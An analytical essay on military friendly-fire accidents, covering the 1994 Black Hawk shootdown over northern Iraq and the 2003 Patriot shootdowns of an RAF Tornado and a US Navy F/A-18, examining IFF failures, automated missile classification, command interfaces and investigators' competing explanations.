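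In *Friendly Fire* (2000), Scott Snook, an Army officer with a doctorate in organisational behaviour, attributed the missing handover to a broken computer terminal that interfered with communication between the two controllers. Leveson and colleagues reject this explanation because en route controllers normally kept responsibility for the helicopters even when the two men sat in their usual places, side by side. They accept that the men might have talked more if they had sat together, but see no guarantee that they would have discussed the helicopters.

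Accounts differ on which controller answered "hits there" to the F-15s' second report. The board's timeline names the zone controller. Leveson and colleagues name the en route controller, as does the main text of *Engineering a Safer World*, although the book also prints the timeline. The difference matters because only the en route controller had spoken to the helicopters, and the zone controller did not know about them. The timeline is the better evidence, since it comes from the board and the F-15s were already on the zone controller's frequency.

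The surveillance section was another possible safeguard, but its members told investigators that they were responsible only for the area south of the 36th parallel, outside the zone. The controllers thought that surveillance handled unknown aircraft everywhere, and Air Force regulations supported them. Leveson and colleagues caution that people facing a possible court-martial had reason to describe their duties narrowly, so the confusion may have been smaller than the testimony suggests.

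### The officer who could stop an attack

The second volume of the Airspace Control Order required crews to report unusual events to the Duke as soon as possible, and to the AWACS crew only if he was unavailable. The order counted any intercept of an unidentified aircraft as an unusual event. Officials told GAO that the order was meant to slow an engagement so that headquarters had time to check. The F-15 pilots reported the contact to a controller but not to the Duke.

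The first volume of the order was less strict and let crews report to either the Duke or the AWACS. Under that wording alone, the pilots' two calls could count as reports, but evidence before the board showed that the pilots had read both volumes.

F-15 pilots had also recently argued with a Duke about this. On about 7 April, a Duke heard two F-15 pilots preparing to attack an Iraqi fighter that they thought was in the zone. He had determined that it was outside and suspected that it was bait for a trap, so he told them to "knock off" the engagement. They did not respond to several calls, and turned back only when he ordered them to return to their patrol point or to base. That evening several F-15 pilots, including those two, asked him whether he was a "combat player" and whether Dukes were too conservative.

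The director of operations at the air headquarters backed the Duke. At the next meeting of squadron representatives, he listened to the F-15 representative's complaints, then told him the Duke's word was final and crews must follow the Airspace Control Order. The wingman in the shootdown commanded the F-15 squadron, but GAO could not establish that he was at this meeting. Officials said the incident and the instruction were well known among the operation's fighter pilots.

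The board's report nevertheless stated as fact that the Duke "had no decision-making authority". The statement came from a former commander of the air component, who had left the post several days before the shootdown. The board thought it could rely on him because all authority over air operations came from that post. A mission director, the director of operations and the former commander's successor all contradicted him in their testimony. The director of operations said that he had given the Dukes power to make urgent decisions, even to end a mission and bring every aircraft home. The December 1993 edition of the Airspace Control Order also stated that their direction was final. The former commander's account is very hard to reconcile with the events of 7 April, when a Duke stopped an attack and his superiors supported him.

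The Duke on 14 April also had the authority to intervene, and he knew about the intercept. He testified that he was working out a plan when he heard the call about a visual identification, and did not think the pilots had committed to an attack. He expected them to tell the AWACS what they intended or ask for guidance, so he took their silence as a sign that they were not about to fire, and their speed surprised him. The board's senior legal adviser argued that the pilots had reason to believe the Duke was listening. They could therefore take his silence as a sign that he did not object.

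GAO thought it was hard to predict whether a direct call to the Duke would have changed the outcome. The Duke was thinking about an Iraqi trap and, according to Andrus, shared the AWACS crew's view that helicopter flights were not an integral part of the air operation. But a call would at least have delayed the pilots, and it might have led the Duke to consult the senior director, who sat next to him and whose screen showed an H from 07:24.

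### Four explanations

An Air Combat Command official who worked on the military justice investigations put the number of separate mistakes at more than 130. A good explanation has to go beyond listing them and show why the AWACS crew stayed silent, why the pilots did not ask the Duke, and why much the same arrangements had produced no major accident for three years.

Andrus traced the board's chain of events back to the task force's failure to give its parts clear guidance. As a result, the Army and Air Force headquarters did not understand their responsibilities and did not integrate the helicopters with other flights. The AWACS crew then made mistakes, the lead pilot misidentified the helicopters, and the wingman failed to correct him. This account is useful because it connects decisions at headquarters with what happened in the cockpit. It also explains why so much depended on the AWACS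 crew, because without the schedule they were the only link between the helicopters and the fighters.

Calling the failures a chain suggests that each one caused the next, which is only partly true. Unclear guidance helps explain why nobody handed the helicopters over, but it did not prevent a controller from mentioning them when the F-15s called. The incompatible radios were a separate problem that even perfect guidance would not have removed. It is also easy to leave failures out of a chain. An Air Force task force that reported in September 1994 named just two breakdowns, both by individual crews: the AWACS crew had not provided an accurate picture, and the F-15 pilots had misidentified the target. It concluded that the shootdown did not indicate a larger problem in the Air Force.

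GAO did not dispute the board's chain of events, but it argued that the board should have discussed the pilots' duty to contact the Duke and the evidence of poor discipline among F-15 pilots. Besides the events of 7 April, there had been near-collisions, unsafe refuelling and unsafe take-offs, so many that the air headquarters held a safety meeting in late February or early March. Pilkington had no experienced F-15 pilot on his staff to help supervise the F-15 pilots. He had asked for one, but a superior told him that none could be spared.

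This is the best explanation of why the pilots did not ask the Duke. They belonged to a group that resented his predecessor's intervention a week earlier, and Pilkington thought they would have lost their chance of a shootdown if they had called up the chain of command. But much of the evidence comes from officials who had reason to emphasise the pilots' faults, including Pilkington and the director of operations, who were both under investigation after the shootdown. The explanation also leaves out the AWACS crew. More careful pilots would have taken longer to fire, but they would still have needed somebody to tell them about the helicopters.

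Investigators disagreed about whether the pilots had broken the rules of engagement. Andrus wrote that the lead pilot fired "within the specified ROE", while *Engineering a Safer World* lists several violations, including his failure to contact the Duke and to confirm hostile intent. The rules are not public, and the relevant part of the board's report is censored. *A Case Study of Rules of Engagement* treats both the pilots' compliance and the suitability of the rules as contested.

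Snook's main explanation is "practical drift", which he defines as "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure". People adjust the rules to suit their own work, and as long as nothing goes wrong, the adjusted version becomes normal. This accounts for the three safe years better than either official explanation. Keeping helicopters with the en route controller was efficient and harmless while they stayed near the border, but it became dangerous when they flew deep into the zone with F-15s behind them. The Black Hawk pilots' habit of using the outside IFF code fits the same pattern. The F-15 pilots' failure to contact the Duke may fit it too, since the board's legal adviser said that such contact "may not have been common practice".

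Drift from written procedure explains several of the communication failures less well, because the written arrangements were themselves at fault. The published schedule gave the helicopters' flight times only "as required", and the published list of aircraft without the newer radios left out the Black Hawks. An official exception let the helicopters enter the zone early, and the AWACS crews had no written procedure for handling them there. Even if everyone had followed the documents exactly, the F-15 pilots would have had no flight times for the helicopters and might still have been unable to talk to them.

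Leveson and colleagues treat safety as a matter of control. At every level of an organisation, someone has to enforce certain limits, such as the rule that fighters must not fire on friendly aircraft. That person needs a reasonably accurate picture of what is happening, a way to give instructions, and feedback that corrects the picture when it is wrong. The analyst maps these levels, from the Joint Chiefs of Staff down to the pilots, and asks at each one which limit failed to hold, what instruction was missing or wrong, and why that had seemed right to the person responsible.

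The method shows that the en route controller did not warn the F-15s, wrongly believed the helicopters were near the border, and had poor feedback because mountains blocked the helicopters' signals and the list of code names was out of reach. It also explains how Pilkington, a conscientious commander, could miss the problem. He saw the helicopter times at F-16 briefings, and when he flew as a regular passenger on the Black Hawks, the AWACS seemed to him to be monitoring them effectively. Both experiences misled him, and he had no formal audit to correct his impression.

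The analysis also explains why the gaps occurred where they did. The Army helicopters and the Air Force fighters had separate lines of command that met only at the top of the task force, so each side could change its radios, staff or habits without the other noticing. Leveson and colleagues call this "asynchronous evolution". Their analysis accounts for the schedule, the radios and the lost liaison post better than the other explanations do.

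The method's weakness is that an analyst can redescribe any accident as a failure of control, and the resulting long lists do not rank the failures by importance. It is also least informative about the pilots. Leveson notes that they acted too quickly, but regards human motives as ultimately unknowable and treats the rivalry with the F-16s as speculation. GAO's evidence about discipline is more useful on this point, even though some of it comes from witnesses with a stake in the matter.

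The evidence supports the view that the F-15 pilots lacked the information mainly because of failures at the interfaces between units, but those failures don't explain everything the pilots and the AWACS crew did without it. In the problems with the schedule, the radios and the missing handover, people followed practices that were normal by their own standards but wrong by another group's. The unqualified crew commander and the unanswered console alert were failures within the AWACS crew. If the F-15 pilots knew that they had to consult the Duke and chose not to, that was disobedience, and better links between the units would not have prevented it.

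### Discipline and corrective action

The Pentagon released the board's findings in July 1994. Defense Secretary William Perry called the shootdown "a tragedy that never should have happened" and approved recommendations to relieve a general and another officer of their duties, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Report Blames Human Error in Copter Tragedy* (1994).

The Air Force investigated 14 officers. Only the AWACS senior director faced a court-martial, which acquitted him. Leveson and colleagues describe the charge as negligent homicide, but GAO's fuller report records it as dereliction of duty. One officer received a formal reprimand as punishment without trial, and nine others received administrative letters of reprimand, admonition or counselling. The Air Force took no adverse action against the remaining three.

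The officer who conducted the preliminary inquiry into the AWACS crew considered charges of negligent homicide but recommended against them because he regarded the pilots' misidentification of the helicopters as an "independent, unforeseeable, intervening act". This reasoning may be sound criminal law, but it is strange given the crew's job, which was to identify aircraft and warn the fighters. Such warnings could prevent fighter pilots from misidentifying friendly aircraft.

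In August 1995, six days after a congressional hearing on the shootdown, the Air Force Chief of Staff added to the penalties. He had found that several officers' performance evaluations did not reflect their failures. He wrote critical letters for the files of seven of them, disqualified both F-15 pilots from flying duties for three years, and barred three of the AWACS officers from controlling aircraft for at least three years.

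Commanders had fixed some of the communication failures much sooner. Within 24 hours of the shootdown, they had ordered that helicopter flight times be included in the Air Tasking Order and had defined the AWACS crew's responsibilities more clearly. They also had radios installed in the Black Hawks that could reach the fighters. Until that work was finished, the fighters had to use ordinary frequencies that the helicopters could hear. The quick change to the schedule suggests that including flight times had never been technically hard, although the helicopters' plans would still change from day to day.

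The Air Force also tried to prepare the AWACS crews better. It retrained and recertified all of them by October 1994, and by August 1996 it had increased the number of crews from 28 to 40, which reduced the strain of repeated deployments. Pilkington's staff finally got an F-15 pilot, and an official at the air headquarters told GAO that the appointment "paid big dividends". Problems in the operation itself took longer to fix. A team that assessed it in the early summer of 1994 made more than 40 recommendations, and a second team that visited in October 1995, 18 months after the shootdown, made another 166.

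## The RAF Tornado shot down by a Patriot battery in March 2003

Unlike the two pilots who misidentified friendly helicopters by sight in 1994, the American soldiers who fired on a British jet in 2003 had only a symbol on a screen to go by, and a computer had already labeled it "anti-radiation missile". The soldiers belonged to a Patriot battery, a US Army unit that fires guided missiles at aircraft and missiles.

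### From the descent to the impact

The jet, Royal Air Force Tornado ZG710, was the second of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004) named its crew as Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main, the pilot, and David Williams, the navigator. Back in Kuwaiti airspace, they completed their checks and noted that the IFF switches were set correctly. Main then began to descend from 23,000 feet (7,000 metres).

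The Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. According to the Ministry of Defence, the symbol on the radar screen indicated an anti-radiation missile coming directly towards the battery. The crew queried the track by IFF, got no reply and launched a missile in what they believed was self-defence. It hit the Tornado at 17,938 feet and killed both men instantly, before either had started to eject. This happened at 23:48 UTC on 22 March, or 02:48 on 23 March in Kuwait, so accounts give either date.

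The battery was operating "autonomously", meaning without its normal links to headquarters. The term does not indicate how much the computer did without the crew. Hawley (2017), a US Army psychologist, explains in *Patriot Wars*, a memoir and analysis, that Patriot has two modes. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. In the British account, the crew decided to launch, which fits semi-automatic mode better. But Hawley writes that after the shootdown, units put their launchers on standby so that the system could stay in automatic mode without firing, which suggests that automatic mode was in common use.

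### A descent that matched the missile criteria

Patriot's computer labels a track as a hostile missile by comparing its flight profile and other characteristics with programmed criteria. The computer analyses speed, range, altitude and angle of descent, among other things, according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. ZG710 met the criteria for an anti-radiation missile as it began to descend towards its base. McCarthy (2013), in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, a thesis that Leveson supervised, calls the manoeuvre a combat landing. In a combat landing, the pilot stays high until shortly before the approach, then dives rapidly towards the runway.

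The criteria were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available around the world. Broad criteria suit an army that may have to fight anywhere, since crews do not need to know in advance which missiles the enemy has. In Kuwait, however, they meant that Patriot could label a friendly jet a missile because it resembled a weapon Iraq did not have. The RAF Board of Inquiry, the official British investigation, thought the criteria should have been "much tauter, based on the known threat from Iraq".

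Iraq fired no anti-radiation missiles at coalition ground forces during the war, according to The Times. The Patriot crew could not have known this on the third day of air strikes, and narrower criteria might have caused the computer to miss a real missile. The Board, however, wanted the criteria to reflect what was already known at the time about Iraq's weapons.

McCarthy argues that battalion headquarters, the level of command above the battery, could have sent narrower criteria by voice, and that the crew could have typed them in. If so, the criteria were too broad partly because of a failure of communication. But McCarthy relied on published reports of the accident, and the British summary does not mention this option.

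An inspector who compared the criteria only with data on the world's missiles might well have approved them. To see the danger, the inspector would also have had to consider how RAF pilots return to base. In that sense it was an interface failure, although the resulting error was inside a single computer.

The missile label also changed which rules applied to the Tornado. The Cove reports that the battery was under a "weapons tight" order, which allowed it to engage only targets identified as hostile. The label was enough to make the Tornado count as hostile, and the crew could then fire in self-defence. Caplin (2004), the defence minister who presented the Board's findings to Parliament, said the rules were "not sufficiently robust" to protect a friendly aircraft whose IFF had failed.

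### Why the IFF query was not a second check

The track had not answered the IFF query, and the computer used the missing reply as one of its criteria for labelling the track as a missile. The label and the missing reply therefore did not give the crew two independent pieces of evidence. The Board concluded that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented both the classification and the engagement.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1 in 50 friendly jets makes a descent that fits the missile profile, that 1 in 50 has a dead transponder, and that the two are unrelated. If the computer applies the missile label only when a jet meets both conditions, it will mislabel 1 friendly jet in 2,500. The crew's own IFF query will catch none of these mistakes, because every mislabelled jet has a dead transponder. A crew that treats the query as an independent test will expect it to catch 49 in 50 of them,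 so it will estimate the risk at 1 in 125,000, 50 times too low.

Repeating the query may work if the first reply was garbled or the aircraft's antenna was briefly hidden, but it cannot help when the transponder has lost power. An independent check would have had to rely on something other than the transponder, such as a report from another unit that had tracked the jet since take-off.

A missing transponder reply is no better evidence of a missile than of an enemy aircraft, and a friendly jet with a broken transponder most needs some other protection. Under Patriot's criteria, the fault that stopped the Tornado from identifying itself also helped cause the system to show it to the crew as a missile.

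### An IFF fault with no warning

Investigators had firmer evidence about the missing IFF reply than in 1994, when much depended on the F-15 pilots' memories. The Patriot battery's Mode 4 interrogator was working throughout the engagement. McCarthy adds that the battery had a data recorder and received no IFF replies from the jet. The Board concluded that the fault was in the Tornado.

Investigators ruled out external damage and found that the navigator had not switched the IFF off, deliberately or by accident. The most likely cause was a power supply failure. They also found that some power failures would not be displayed to the crew, and The Times reported that this failure had also disabled the cockpit warning light. FlightGlobal reported that the equipment appeared to work normally. When the crew checked the switches on the way home, they could confirm only that the settings were right.

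Nobody has established when the IFF failed. Ground crew tested Mode 4 successfully before the engines started. An RAF Regiment unit armed with Rapier anti-aircraft missiles regularly checked the IFF of departing aircraft and did not report or log a fault with ZG710. But the Board found no firm evidence that the Tornado had responded to any IFF query during the mission.

The Rapier unit reported no problem, but this is therefore poor evidence that the IFF was working at take-off. McCarthy suggests the unit may have failed to query the jet, missed the lack of a reply or had faulty equipment. Air traffic controllers and AWACS crews also commonly query aircraft as they enter controlled airspace. He recommends finding out why nobody reported the problem during the mission.

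In effect, people took the lack of a report from the Rapier unit as a sign that the jet's IFF was working, and the lack of a transponder reply as a sign that the jet was a missile. If a rule had required someone to confirm a successful reply, a missing confirmation would have been a warning that the IFF might not be working.

Commanders had introduced a rule like this in northern Iraq after the Black Hawk shootdown, but the procedures that ZG710's crew followed nine years later did not include a positive challenge and response, according to The Cove.

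The ground check had another gap, since the procedures at the time required testing only Mode 4. Testing Mode 1 as well would have been sensible, but it would not have revealed a power failure that happened after the check. McCarthy also points out that ground crews would presumably test a transponder with the same codes they had just loaded. Such a test shows that the equipment works, but not that other units are using the same codes. There is no evidence that ZG710 had the wrong codes, but the test would miss an error like the Black Hawks' Mode 1 setting.

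If the crew had known about the fault, they could have used an existing procedure for aircraft whose IFF had failed. Even then they might not have been safe, because the Board found the instructions on flying without IFF misleading and counted them as a contributory factor. The failed transponder and the missing warning were component failures, while the misleading instructions were an interface failure between their authors and the crews who had to rely on them.

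### Missing codes and a radio relay

All coalition aircraft in Iraq used Mode 1 alongside Mode 4. The Patriot battery had no Mode 1 codes loaded, so it could identify friendly aircraft only by Mode 4. The Board concluded that this made the accident more likely.

That judgement is reasonable for aircraft in general but less convincing for ZG710. The Mode 1 codes would have helped only if the fault had affected Mode 4 alone. If a power failure had disabled the whole transponder, the jet could not have answered in Mode 1 either. The lack of firm evidence for any reply during the mission suggests a wider failure but does not prove one.

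The codes were probably missing because the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. Meanwhile, the crew reached battalion headquarters by radio through a nearby battery, which had its own voice and data links. The Board thought the lack of a direct link might have made it harder to get the codes. According to McCarthy, batteries normally receive this kind of set-up information over the data link, so the crew would have had to get the codes some other way and enter them by hand.

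The late shipment also left the crew without a data link, so they could not see the tracks that other units were sharing. The Board thought that this wider picture would have made them more likely to recognise ZG710 as a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF. The Cove mentions that the other Tornado in the pair had a working IFF. A crew that knew two friendly jets were returning together would have had a reason to question the missile label on one of them.

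ZG710 was not sending IFF replies, so other units could have identified it only from its flight plan, its radar track since take-off or its position near the lead aircraft. The wider picture would have helped only if they had done so and the Patriot crew had trusted that information over their own computer, although the Army had taught crews to trust the computer instead.

The radio relay was a poor substitute because a question had to go through the other battery to headquarters, and the answer had to come back the same way. McCarthy thinks the crew probably did not have time for this once they believed a missile was coming at them. But the relay could have carried the Mode 1 codes, or a general warning about returning aircraft, hours or days earlier.

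Commanders knew that the equipment had not arrived. McCarthy describes the decision to operate without it as deliberate, because the battery had to protect ground troops from missile attack. Iraq did fire ballistic missiles at Kuwait, so keeping the battery out of action would have put those troops at greater risk. The rules could have let the battery engage ballistic missiles while placing tighter limits on self-defence against other tracks. Instead, they gave a crew with a reduced picture of the airspace the authority to fire on the computer's classification.

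### A return route within range

ZG710 followed the published speed and height procedures for returning to Ali Al Salem. But the people who wrote those procedures had not accounted for where the Patriot batteries were or which areas their missiles were likely to cover. The Board thought the jet might have flown a different route if they had.

In July 2003, before either country had released its findings, Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* suggested that the crew had made a mistake, stating that the Tornado had "reportedly failed" to return through a zone cleared for friendly aircraft. The article also gave the wrong date for the shootdown. The Board's finding about speed and height does not directly show whether the jet was in the right place, but the Board criticised the planning of the route and found no fault in how the crew flew it. The Cove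 goes further and describes ZG710 as complying with all the published airspace measures.

The planning problem resembles the separation between Army helicopters and Air Force fighters in 1994. An air operations centre in Saudi Arabia coordinated the airspace and had tactical control of air defence, while the land commander in Kuwait had operational command of the US Army's Patriot units. Both headquarters and the local radar control centre had liaison staff, so the links that had disappeared in northern Iraq formally existed here, but the Board still found "a breakdown in planning and communication".

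Rerouting aircraft would not have fully solved the problem, because Patriot batteries have to be near the places they protect, which may include air bases. Planners could still have chosen a gentler descent, kept returning jets out of the most dangerous areas, or given every battery the routes and times of expected arrivals. Sharing the routes and times would have required the same missing communications equipment, unless someone had passed the information by voice.

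### One minute or ten seconds

The Ministry of Defence said the crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, said they had "less than 10 seconds". A crew with ten seconds can do little more than accept or reject the computer's label, while a minute would give it time to watch how the track develops.

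The two figures may describe different intervals. The Board may have counted from the moment the missile symbol appeared, while Hawley may have counted only the time left after the crew had queried the track. He does not say when his ten seconds start or end. He also gives the figure in a sentence about ballistic missiles, which arrive much faster than aircraft, so he may have applied a typical ballistic-missile figure to the wrong kind of engagement. Patriot had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, not a ballistic one. Both explanations are guesses, and neither Hawley nor the Board addresses the difference.

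Hawley's figure deserves some weight because his team read documents from the boards of inquiry, including classified material, and interviewed Patriot specialists, but he mentions it only in passing. The British figure is the better one to use because it comes from an investigation that had the Tornado's data recorder and witness statements from both countries.

Other published times do not settle how long the operators had to decide. The Cove gives three minutes from the missile classification to the destruction of the jet, which could include one minute for the decision and two for other steps and the interceptor's flight. U.S. Air Forces Central quotes a Patriot officer saying that operators may have "as little as 30 seconds", but she was describing engagements in general.

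The Times also gave the crew 60 seconds, and put the Tornado about 16 miles (26 km) from the battery when the missile hit, or "one minute's flying time". Covering that distance in a minute would take 960 miles per hour, which is well above the speed of sound and unlikely for a jet coming in to land, so the distance does not confirm the time. It does count against the account in ARI's *Minutes to seconds to machines running the whole show*, an article on automated weapons, which allows less than ten seconds from detection to impact. The interceptor would have had to average more than 5,700 miles per hour to travel 16 miles in that time, even if nobody spent any of it making a decision.

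The length of the decision matters because the Board found that, if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified ZG710 as its flight path changed. An anti-radiation missile has to keep heading for the radar, while a jet on its way to an air base will eventually turn or level off. By watching the flight path, the crew could have gained new evidence that did not depend on IFF.

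But waiting would have been dangerous if the missile had been real. The Board did not publish how long the crew would have needed to wait, or how late they could safely have fired. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had given them little practice in recognising false alarms. They had about a minute, so they could probably have waited briefly, but their training gave them little reason to.

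### Responsibility and repairs

The British and American investigators agreed that the Patriot crew had followed their rules. US Central Command, which ran the war, found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense", according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Central Command found no negligence, and nobody was charged or disciplined.

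US Central Command officials attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder. The RAF Board listed eight contributory factors, five of which concerned Patriot: its missile criteria, rules of engagement, firing doctrine and training, autonomous operation, and IFF procedures. The Board's account is more convincing because a failed transponder, though necessary for this accident, does not normally get an aircraft shot down. However, American investigators also warned that operators must never become "overly reliant" on their machines, according to Aviation Week's *Tornado shoot-down lesson*.

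A British coroner later judged the deaths "entirely avoidable" and blamed "glaring failures" that had led the battery to label the jet as a missile, according to the Irish Examiner's *British airman's death 'entirely avoidable'*. This is consistent with the finding that the crew obeyed their rules, because the rules and the criteria were among the problems.

FlightGlobal reported that the Ministry of Defence described the circumstances as "unique". The exact combination may have been unique, but any friendly aircraft with a dead transponder could have been at risk if it descended towards a battery using the same criteria. A later Defense Science Board report on Patriot, which McCarthy summarises, counted more than 41,000 coalition flights and over 60 Patriot units in the war. The batteries therefore had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft, so even a rare coincidence was likely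 to happen eventually.

The RAF Board made 12 recommendations, including research into how the Tornado's IFF could fail and closer coordination between the people who planned airspace and those who used it. The head of RAF Strike Command added three more:

- After take-off, every aircraft should complete an IFF challenge and response with a suitable control authority.
- Engineers should modify the Tornado so that every type of IFF failure triggers a cockpit warning.
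- Commanders should review their doctrine to improve liaison and airspace coordination at the air operations centre.

The first two work best together. A cockpit warning can catch a transponder that fails after the check, provided the warning does not depend on the power supply whose failure it is meant to report. The check can catch a wrong code, which the warning cannot. By May 2004 the Ministry was implementing the recommendations, and The Times reported that steps had been taken to install a new IFF system in all Tornados.

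These measures made it less likely that another Tornado would fail to identify itself on the way home without its crew knowing, but they did not change how a Patriot battery would classify one that did. The Americans controlled the missile criteria, the rules of engagement and the training, so the RAF Board recommended sending its full report to the US investigators and having British liaison officers follow up on what the US did.

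## The F-16 and the Navy F/A-18 in the Patriot incidents that followed

Two more friendly-fire incidents followed within 10 days of the Tornado loss. On 24 March 2003 an American F-16 pilot fired at a Patriot radar. On 2 April Patriot missiles killed Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy pilot, after the operators mistook his F/A-18C for a ballistic missile.

### An American radar mistaken for an Iraqi one

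The first pilot was flying a US Air Force F-16 about 30 miles (48 km) south of the Iraqi city of Najaf when his equipment warned him that a radar had locked on to him. He fired an American anti-radiation missile, which hit the radar of a Patriot battery. US Central Command announced that the missile had damaged the radar but caused no American casualties, according to Fox News' *F-16 fires on Patriot missile battery*. A defence official quoted in Dawn's *F-16 attacks Patriot radar* (2003) said the crew escaped injury because the radar stood some distance from the rest of the battery.

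Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, a study of how flawed software development contributes to military accidents, dates the F-16's attack to two days after the Tornado loss and says the pilot destroyed the whole battery. But Central Command said on Tuesday 25 March that the attack had happened on Monday, and the reports from that week mention damage only to the radar. Ding also counts the three incidents as a quarter of Patriot's 12 engagements in the war, although no Patriot fired at the F-16. Hawley counts two friendly aircraft among 11 engagements, which fits the nine Iraqi missiles that the Army says it intercepted.

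The pilot mistook a friendly radar for an enemy one, the reverse of the Patriot crew's mistake a day earlier. IFF could not have helped him, because it lets a battery check whether an aircraft is friendly but gave him no way to check a radar on the ground. Philip Coyle, a former head of testing at the Pentagon, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* that the pilot may have thought the radar was Iraqi and "did the right thing".

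The battery may have made the first mistake. Government Executive reported that the crew had left the battery running automatically while they took cover, and that it had wrongly identified the F-16 as an enemy. If so, each side treated the other as hostile within a short time. Robert Riggs, a television reporter travelling with Patriot troops, recalled in The Register's *Patriot missile* (2004) that they all mistook the attack for Iraqi mortar fire.

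The Air Force insisted that the pilot had not known the radar was American. Trench Art, a website drawing on Benjamin Lambeth's history of the air war, also quotes an unnamed F-16 pilot who was not sorry about the attack. He said Patriots "were locking us up on a regular basis", and now there was one fewer radar to do it. His remark shows how much pilots resented the batteries, but it is not evidence that the pilot who fired recognised the radar. If that pilot did recognise it, the attack was deliberate and did not result from an interface failure.

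Other pilots had dealt with a Patriot lock by manoeuvring hard and calling an AWACS to get the battery to break it off. This could resolve the confusion, but it relied on a third party, and a pilot who believes a missile is about to launch may not want to wait for an answer.

### What the Patriot operators saw on 2 April

Central Command took more than 20 months to publish a summary of its findings on White's death. According to the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), White's jet and another F/A-18 were near Karbala in central Iraq, returning to the aircraft carrier USS Kitty Hawk, when a Patriot battery mistook White's jet for an Iraqi missile. The battery notified its coordination centre, the battalion post that directs several batteries, and the centre designated the jet's flight path as a missile track.

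Seconds later, another battery, closer to the front line, also detected the jet and mistook it for a missile. The crew concluded that it was heading for them and the unit they were defending. The centre ordered the launch of two missiles.

*Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004) adds details from Army sources. Riggs had left the forward unit, Echo Battery, before the shootdown, so his account of that night is second-hand. Just after midnight, Echo's screens clearly showed friendly aircraft in the region. They also showed a ballistic missile, with a launch point in Iraq and a predicted impact on Echo's position. The missile symbol indicated that several batteries were tracking it, and it did not resemble any of the false tracks the crew had seen before. Echo was probably the second battery in Central Command's account, since both were far forward and both seemed to be the missile's target.

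Echo's operators could have opened a display showing whether the object was flying at missile or aircraft speed, but according to Riggs's sources, the Patriots launched before anyone could check. The crews had some reason to hurry. Intelligence officers had predicted heavy attacks with chemical warheads in the area, and some Iraqi rockets left a battery only about 90 seconds to detect and engage them, according to the Arms Control Association's *Army Report Details Patriot Record in Iraq War*.

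The Patriot operators also had less to decide than an air defence crew normally does. The Los Angeles Times reported that no Iraqi aircraft flew during the war. Any aircraft overhead therefore belonged to the coalition, and the operators only had to tell aircraft from missiles. Coyle argued that if Patriot could not do this, its crews needed much more restrictive rules of engagement. Neither The Washington Post nor Riggs reports whether White's jet answered an IFF query.

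A third battery nearly shot down the other F/A-18. The crew of Alpha Battery, about 100 miles south of Echo, saw that jet's symbol change from "unknown" to a ballistic missile. They had orders to launch, but they were farther from the supposed threat and had more time, so their officers waited to examine the flight data and did not fire. This is the best evidence that a closer look could have saved White, although Riggs does not say what the data showed.

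According to Riggs, none of the battalion's data recorders was working, so investigators had little to check these accounts against. Soldiers had often complained to his team that the recorders broke down and that spares were scarce. His sources may also be unreliable about what appeared on the screens. They told him that the battery that shot down the Tornado had seen a cruise missile, but the British investigation established that the label was "anti-radiation missile".

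### How one report can look like two

The reports from the two batteries and the centre made everyone "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile", in the words of Central Command's summary. That confidence was justified only if each of them had reached the conclusion separately. A label can instead travel out from one unit and come back as apparent confirmation:

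```
Battery A reports a missile                  (documented)
  → the centre creates a missile track       (documented)
  → Battery B's screen shows that track      (inferred)
  → Battery B also reports a missile         (documented)
  → the centre sees two batteries agreeing   (documented)
  → Battery A learns that others agree       (inferred)
  → all three become more confident          (documented)
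```

The steps marked "documented" come from Central Command's summary, as The Washington Post reported it. Nobody has published a record of what the second battery's crew saw before they decided. But Riggs's sources described a symbol showing that several batteries were tracking the missile, which suggests that the shared track had reached Echo's screen before the launch.

That symbol may have been accurate and still misled the crew, because several radars can track the same object without several crews having judged it to be a missile. A display would be more useful if it showed which unit first assigned the label and which units only received it.

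A second report can add much more evidence when it is independent than when it repeats the first. In a made-up case, friendly jets outnumber enemy missiles by 100 to 1, and each battery recognises 9 in 10 missiles but also mislabels 1 in 100 jets as missiles. After one report of a missile, the chance that the object is a missile is about 47%. A second, fully independent report raises it to 99%. If the second battery only repeats the first one's label, the chance stays at 47%, even if everyone feels more certain.

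The 2 April shootdown probably fell between these extremes. The second battery did detect the jet, so its crew had some evidence of their own. But it used the same kind of radar and software as the first, so whatever misled one system could have misled the other. In the made-up case, if the second battery mislabels half of the jets that the first has mislabelled, its report raises the chance only to about 62%. This dependence would remain even if the data link between the batteries were cut. The crews needed a different kind of evidence, such as the object's speed or an AWACS crew's knowledge of where the Navy jets were.

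### An order to get ready

According to Central Command's summary, the coordination centre ordered the launch. Hawley gives a different account, in which nobody in the centre meant to fire yet. Commanders had kept the launchers on standby since the Tornado loss because they wanted a second look before Patriot fired. On 2 April the centre's tactical director, the officer controlling the engagement, gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare them. But the batteries were set to engage ballistic missiles automatically, and only the standby setting had been preventing a launch, so the first available launcher fired.

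Riggs's sources had described much the same thing 13 years earlier. They said an officer in the centre told Echo to bring its launchers up to "operate", which set off an automatic launch. Hawley and Riggs may have relied on some of the same people, but their agreement makes it likely that Central Command's summary left out an important step. An officer who orders a launch has decided to fire, but in Hawley's account the tactical director either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it under pressure.

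This is a clear interface failure. The order arrived intact and the equipment worked as designed, but "ready" meant preparation to the officer, while the software treated a ready launcher as permission to fire. In the 1994 shootdown, the lead F-15 pilot could have asked his wingman what "Tally two" meant. The Patriot software acted on the launchers' new status with no pause for clarification. The safeguard had turned a routine step in preparing a launcher into the decision to fire.

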